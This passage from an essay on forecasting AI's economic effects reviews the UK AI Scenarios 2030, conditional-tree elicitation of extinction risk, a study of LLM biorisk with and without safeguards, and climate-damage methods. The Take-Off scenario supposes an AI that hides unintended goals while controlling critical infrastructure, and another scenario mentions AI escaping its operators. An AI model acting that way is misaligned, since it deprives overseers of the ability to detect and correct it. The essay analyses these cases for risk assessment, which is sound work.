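The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) comes closer than the OECD paper to separating capability from control. It describes five futures for policymakers to test their plans against and scores each from 1 to 5 on six scales. The "security" scale, on which higher scores are better, covers whether AI acts as intended, whether people can control it, and how much damage malicious users do.

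| Scenario | Capability | Security | Adoption | Economic growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 4 | 1 | Minimal benefit from AI |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 2 | 3 | Modest benefit |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 5 | 4 | Back to the rates of the early 2000s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 4 | 5 | Job losses and profits going abroad cancel most of the benefit |
| Take-Off | 5 | 1 | 4 | As fast as in the post-war boom |

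Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but very different security. Open Frontier includes frequent cyberattacks and AI systems that escape their operators, yet its economy benefits more from AI. Firms in Open Frontier also use AI much more, so the comparison doesn't show that poor security is good for growth. To isolate the effect of control, the office would need two scenarios that differ only in security.

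It would also need a scenario in which very capable AI stays under control, since the only scenario with the highest capability score has the lowest security score. The original version of the exercise, from 2023, used five scales with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team discarded the implausible ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. This method is good for finding futures that challenge policymakers, but it leaves some combinations of capability and control without a scenario. The office also treats the likelihood of each scenario as out of scope and describes growth mostly in words, so nobody can calculate average growth across the scenarios.

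Take-Off shows how a definition based on observable events can miss a misaligned AI system. In it, the leading AI system has acquired goals its developers did not intend and hides them. Incidents look isolated, fixes appear to work, and the system controls critical infrastructure while the economy booms. Severe harm comes only in the outlook to 2040. A forecaster who checked the three definitions of partial failure in 2030 might find that none had been met and record the boom as growth with AI under control.

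"No failure observed" would be a more accurate name for that branch. Forecasters could also estimate the probability that control has already been lost without anyone noticing, and extend the forecast by a decade or more so that delayed harm has time to appear. Both remedies are limited, because nobody can check that estimate at the time and a longer forecast is less certain about everything else.

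### Finding informative events

A conditional tree is a set of linked questions about events that would change someone's mind about a distant outcome. McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, developed the method between May 2022 and October 2023. They interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each participant estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, then named events that were at least 10 percent likely and would greatly change the estimate.

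The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and what they would think of the extinction risk if it did or did not happen. Their answers should pass the same check as the table. Suppose someone sees a 1 percent risk of extinction, and an event with a 10 percent chance would raise it to 5.5 percent. If the event doesn't happen, the risk has to fall to 0.5 percent, because

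**0.10 × 5.5 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 1.0**

McCaslin and colleagues rank the questions by how much the answer is expected to change a forecaster's mind. A question about an event that would change the forecaster's mind completely scores low if the event almost certainly won't happen. They compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, theirs were nine times more informative on average.

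The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. A question about machines matching human intelligence scored about 45 times lower, so these forecasters seem to learn little about whether people will survive AI from how capable it becomes. This supports defining the branches by harm, though the evidence is weak because there were only eight forecasters. Even the best question provided only 6.3 percent of the information that a perfect one would, so no single event will settle whether people survive. The experts, who were more worried about AI than the superforecasters, gave more weight to whether researchers had succeeded in aligning it.

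The process was also resource-intensive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and perhaps using language models for some of the work. They acknowledge that forecasters answered very quickly, which is a particular concern for small probabilities. Three or four events would probably be enough for a forecaster who wants an economic projection to account for whether AI stays under control.

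Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators. The series runs until 2100, and nobody could collect a prize for predicting extinction, so a forecaster who cares only about the score should give extinction a probability close to zero.

One remedy, proposed in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, is reciprocal scoring, which rewards skilled forecasters for predicting each other's judgements. Researchers can pay the winners immediately. The method works well if the easiest way to predict what other careful people will conclude is to think carefully about the question. But if the whole group shares a mistaken belief, it rewards people for repeating that belief.

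Another option is to give more weight to forecasters who have been right about nearer events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. The two groups' median estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 had differed sixfold, and their accuracy so far is no reason to prefer either estimate.

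### Biological risk with and without safeguards

The best example of a forecast that varies both capability and control comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs) by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They repeated the estimate for each of 13 AI capabilities, and for some of these both with and without safeguards.

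| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They include measures to stop users from tricking a model into giving dangerous help and a legal requirement for companies that make genetic material to check their customers and orders.

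If an epidemic that just meets the threshold costs $1 trillion, these percentages imply that the added risk has an expected cost of $9.5 billion a year without safeguards and $1 billion with them. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, gets a much larger figure from a smaller increase in risk than in the case without safeguards. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make complex viruses, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. That would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damages. These numbers imply around two million deaths per epidemic, so the assumed severity affects the result far more than the difference in probability does. Both dollar estimates mostly measure the value of lives, and neither is a forecast of lost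 GDP.

One of the conditions had already come true. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If everyone had revised their forecasts as the conditional answers implied, the estimated risk for 2028 would have risen towards 1.5 percent. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters, the median was still 0.3 percent, even though their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. Different people took part, however, and some may not have known about the test or considered it important.

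Parry and colleagues also recorded how the same forecasters responded to new evidence. In a trial with 153 novices and AI models from mid-2025, 5.2 percent of those with access to AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without it. Of the 65 forecasters who returned after the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

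They then imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7 percent. The trial would be evidence that AI had become more dangerous, but it would not cause an outbreak. The answers about safeguards are closer to estimates of cause and effect, but they have a similar problem. If governments require screening only after a near miss, the worlds with screening will already be more dangerous. A survey can reduce this confusion by specifying that the screening law passes for reasons unrelated to the danger. Randomised trials can measure some of the steps, such as how much AI helps a novice, but not the chance of an epidemic.

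Small probabilities are hard to elicit and to check in all of this work. In the later survey, a quarter of forecasters put the outbreak risk at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter at or above 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The forum comment *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking for odds, such as 1 in 300, and using comparisons with other risks. This may help forecasters express their beliefs more accurately, but it can't show whose forecasts are right. An event with a 0.3 percent yearly chance happens about once in 330 years, so its absence in 2028 would be almost no evidence for or against any of the forecasts. Forecasters agreed more closely after seeing the trial results and each other's answers, but this is encouraging only if their forecasts also became more accurate.

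### How climate economists added the damage

Climate economists have already tried to add a missing loss, the damage from climate change, to long-run growth forecasts. Many of them use the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, which describe how population and GDP might grow over the century without that damage. PRIO's *Common climate impact assessments underestimate future vulnerability* criticises the pathways for also leaving out wars and political crises. It argues that even the most pessimistic pathway is therefore too optimistic for poor countries.

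The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, builds its scenarios on a middle pathway. *Note on key assumptions of NGFS long-term scenarios Phase V* (Ju, Anz and colleagues, 2025) reports that world GDP on this pathway rises from $112 trillion in 2015 to $641 trillion in 2100. The network then subtracts its estimate of the damage from warming. *How to Include the Effects of Rising Temperatures in Long-Term GDP Projections* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2025) gives similar guidance for the IMF.

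Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done* reports that in November 2024 the network tripled its damage estimates, to 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100. It objects that the scenarios still assume strong growth despite severe warming. Subtracting 30 percent from $641 trillion leaves $449 trillion, four times the output of 2015. Subtracting a loss from a forecast doesn't help much if the underlying growth is implausible in a damaged world.

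The new estimates relied on one paper in the journal *Nature*, which the authors retracted in December 2025. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that critics had found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Without that country, the results were close to earlier estimates, which were about a third as large. Another critic said that the paper understated its uncertainty. The authors' revised analysis widens the range but lowers the estimated loss of income by mid-century only from 19 to 17 percent. That critic says the problem remains.

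The dispute over estimates of climate damage goes beyond one paper. Pielke's *Too Big to Fail* quotes a critique that cites a test of 800 plausible estimation methods, whose results ranged from large benefits to large losses. *Recalibrating climate risk* reports that estimates for 3°C of warming can differ fourteenfold and recommends publishing ranges, such as a loss of 44 to 88 percent. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that the threat remains even when the size of the damage is disputed. That is correct, and it applies equally to AI. An economist who rejects every published estimate of the loss from AI failure still has no reason to assume that the loss would be zero.

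AI forecasters can keep growth and damage separate, as the network did. When the paper was retracted, NGFS (2025) could list the results that depended on it and confirm that the others were unaffected. It promised a new method for the next scenarios, due at the end of 2026. A forecaster who publishes separate numbers for output with AI under control, the chance that control fails, and the loss if it does can replace one without discarding the others. Using several estimates of the loss would also avoid the network's mistake of relying on one.

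Climate economists' method of estimating damage applies less well to AI. They can compare decades of weather with GDP in many countries, but Ju and colleagues acknowledge that this misses extremes with no historical precedent, sea-level rise and future adaptation. Almost every serious AI failure would be unprecedented. Researchers also have no instrument for measuring how well people control AI, whereas they can measure warming with thermometers.

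One of the network's tools assumes that most climate impacts depend on how warm the world gets, not on when it gets there. The impacts of AI probably also depend on the speed of progress, because society needs time to adapt. Some climate damage is already certain, so economists argue mostly about its size. But a serious AI failure might never happen, so a forecast needs to include its probability as well as the loss it would cause.

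### What a forecast could disclose

Ju and colleagues begin their note with a notice to readers. It identifies the disputed damage estimates, lists the results that use them, and warns that climate change could turn out worse than in the scenarios. An AI forecast could include a similar notice next to its headline number. A forecaster unwilling to estimate the chance of failure could omit that line and still publish the break-even probability. With the invented numbers from the table, the notice would read:

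> If AI systems do what their developers and users intend, people can stop them, and nobody uses them to cause serious harm, output in 2036 will on average be 9 percent higher than it would be without AI. We estimate a 9.4 percent chance of a partial failure and a 1.6 percent chance of a catastrophe. Including both lowers the average gain to 6 percent. With the losses we assume, a 32 percent chance of failure would cancel the gain. We count only failures that meet our published definitions, and we exclude any loss of control that nobody has noticed and any harm after 2036.
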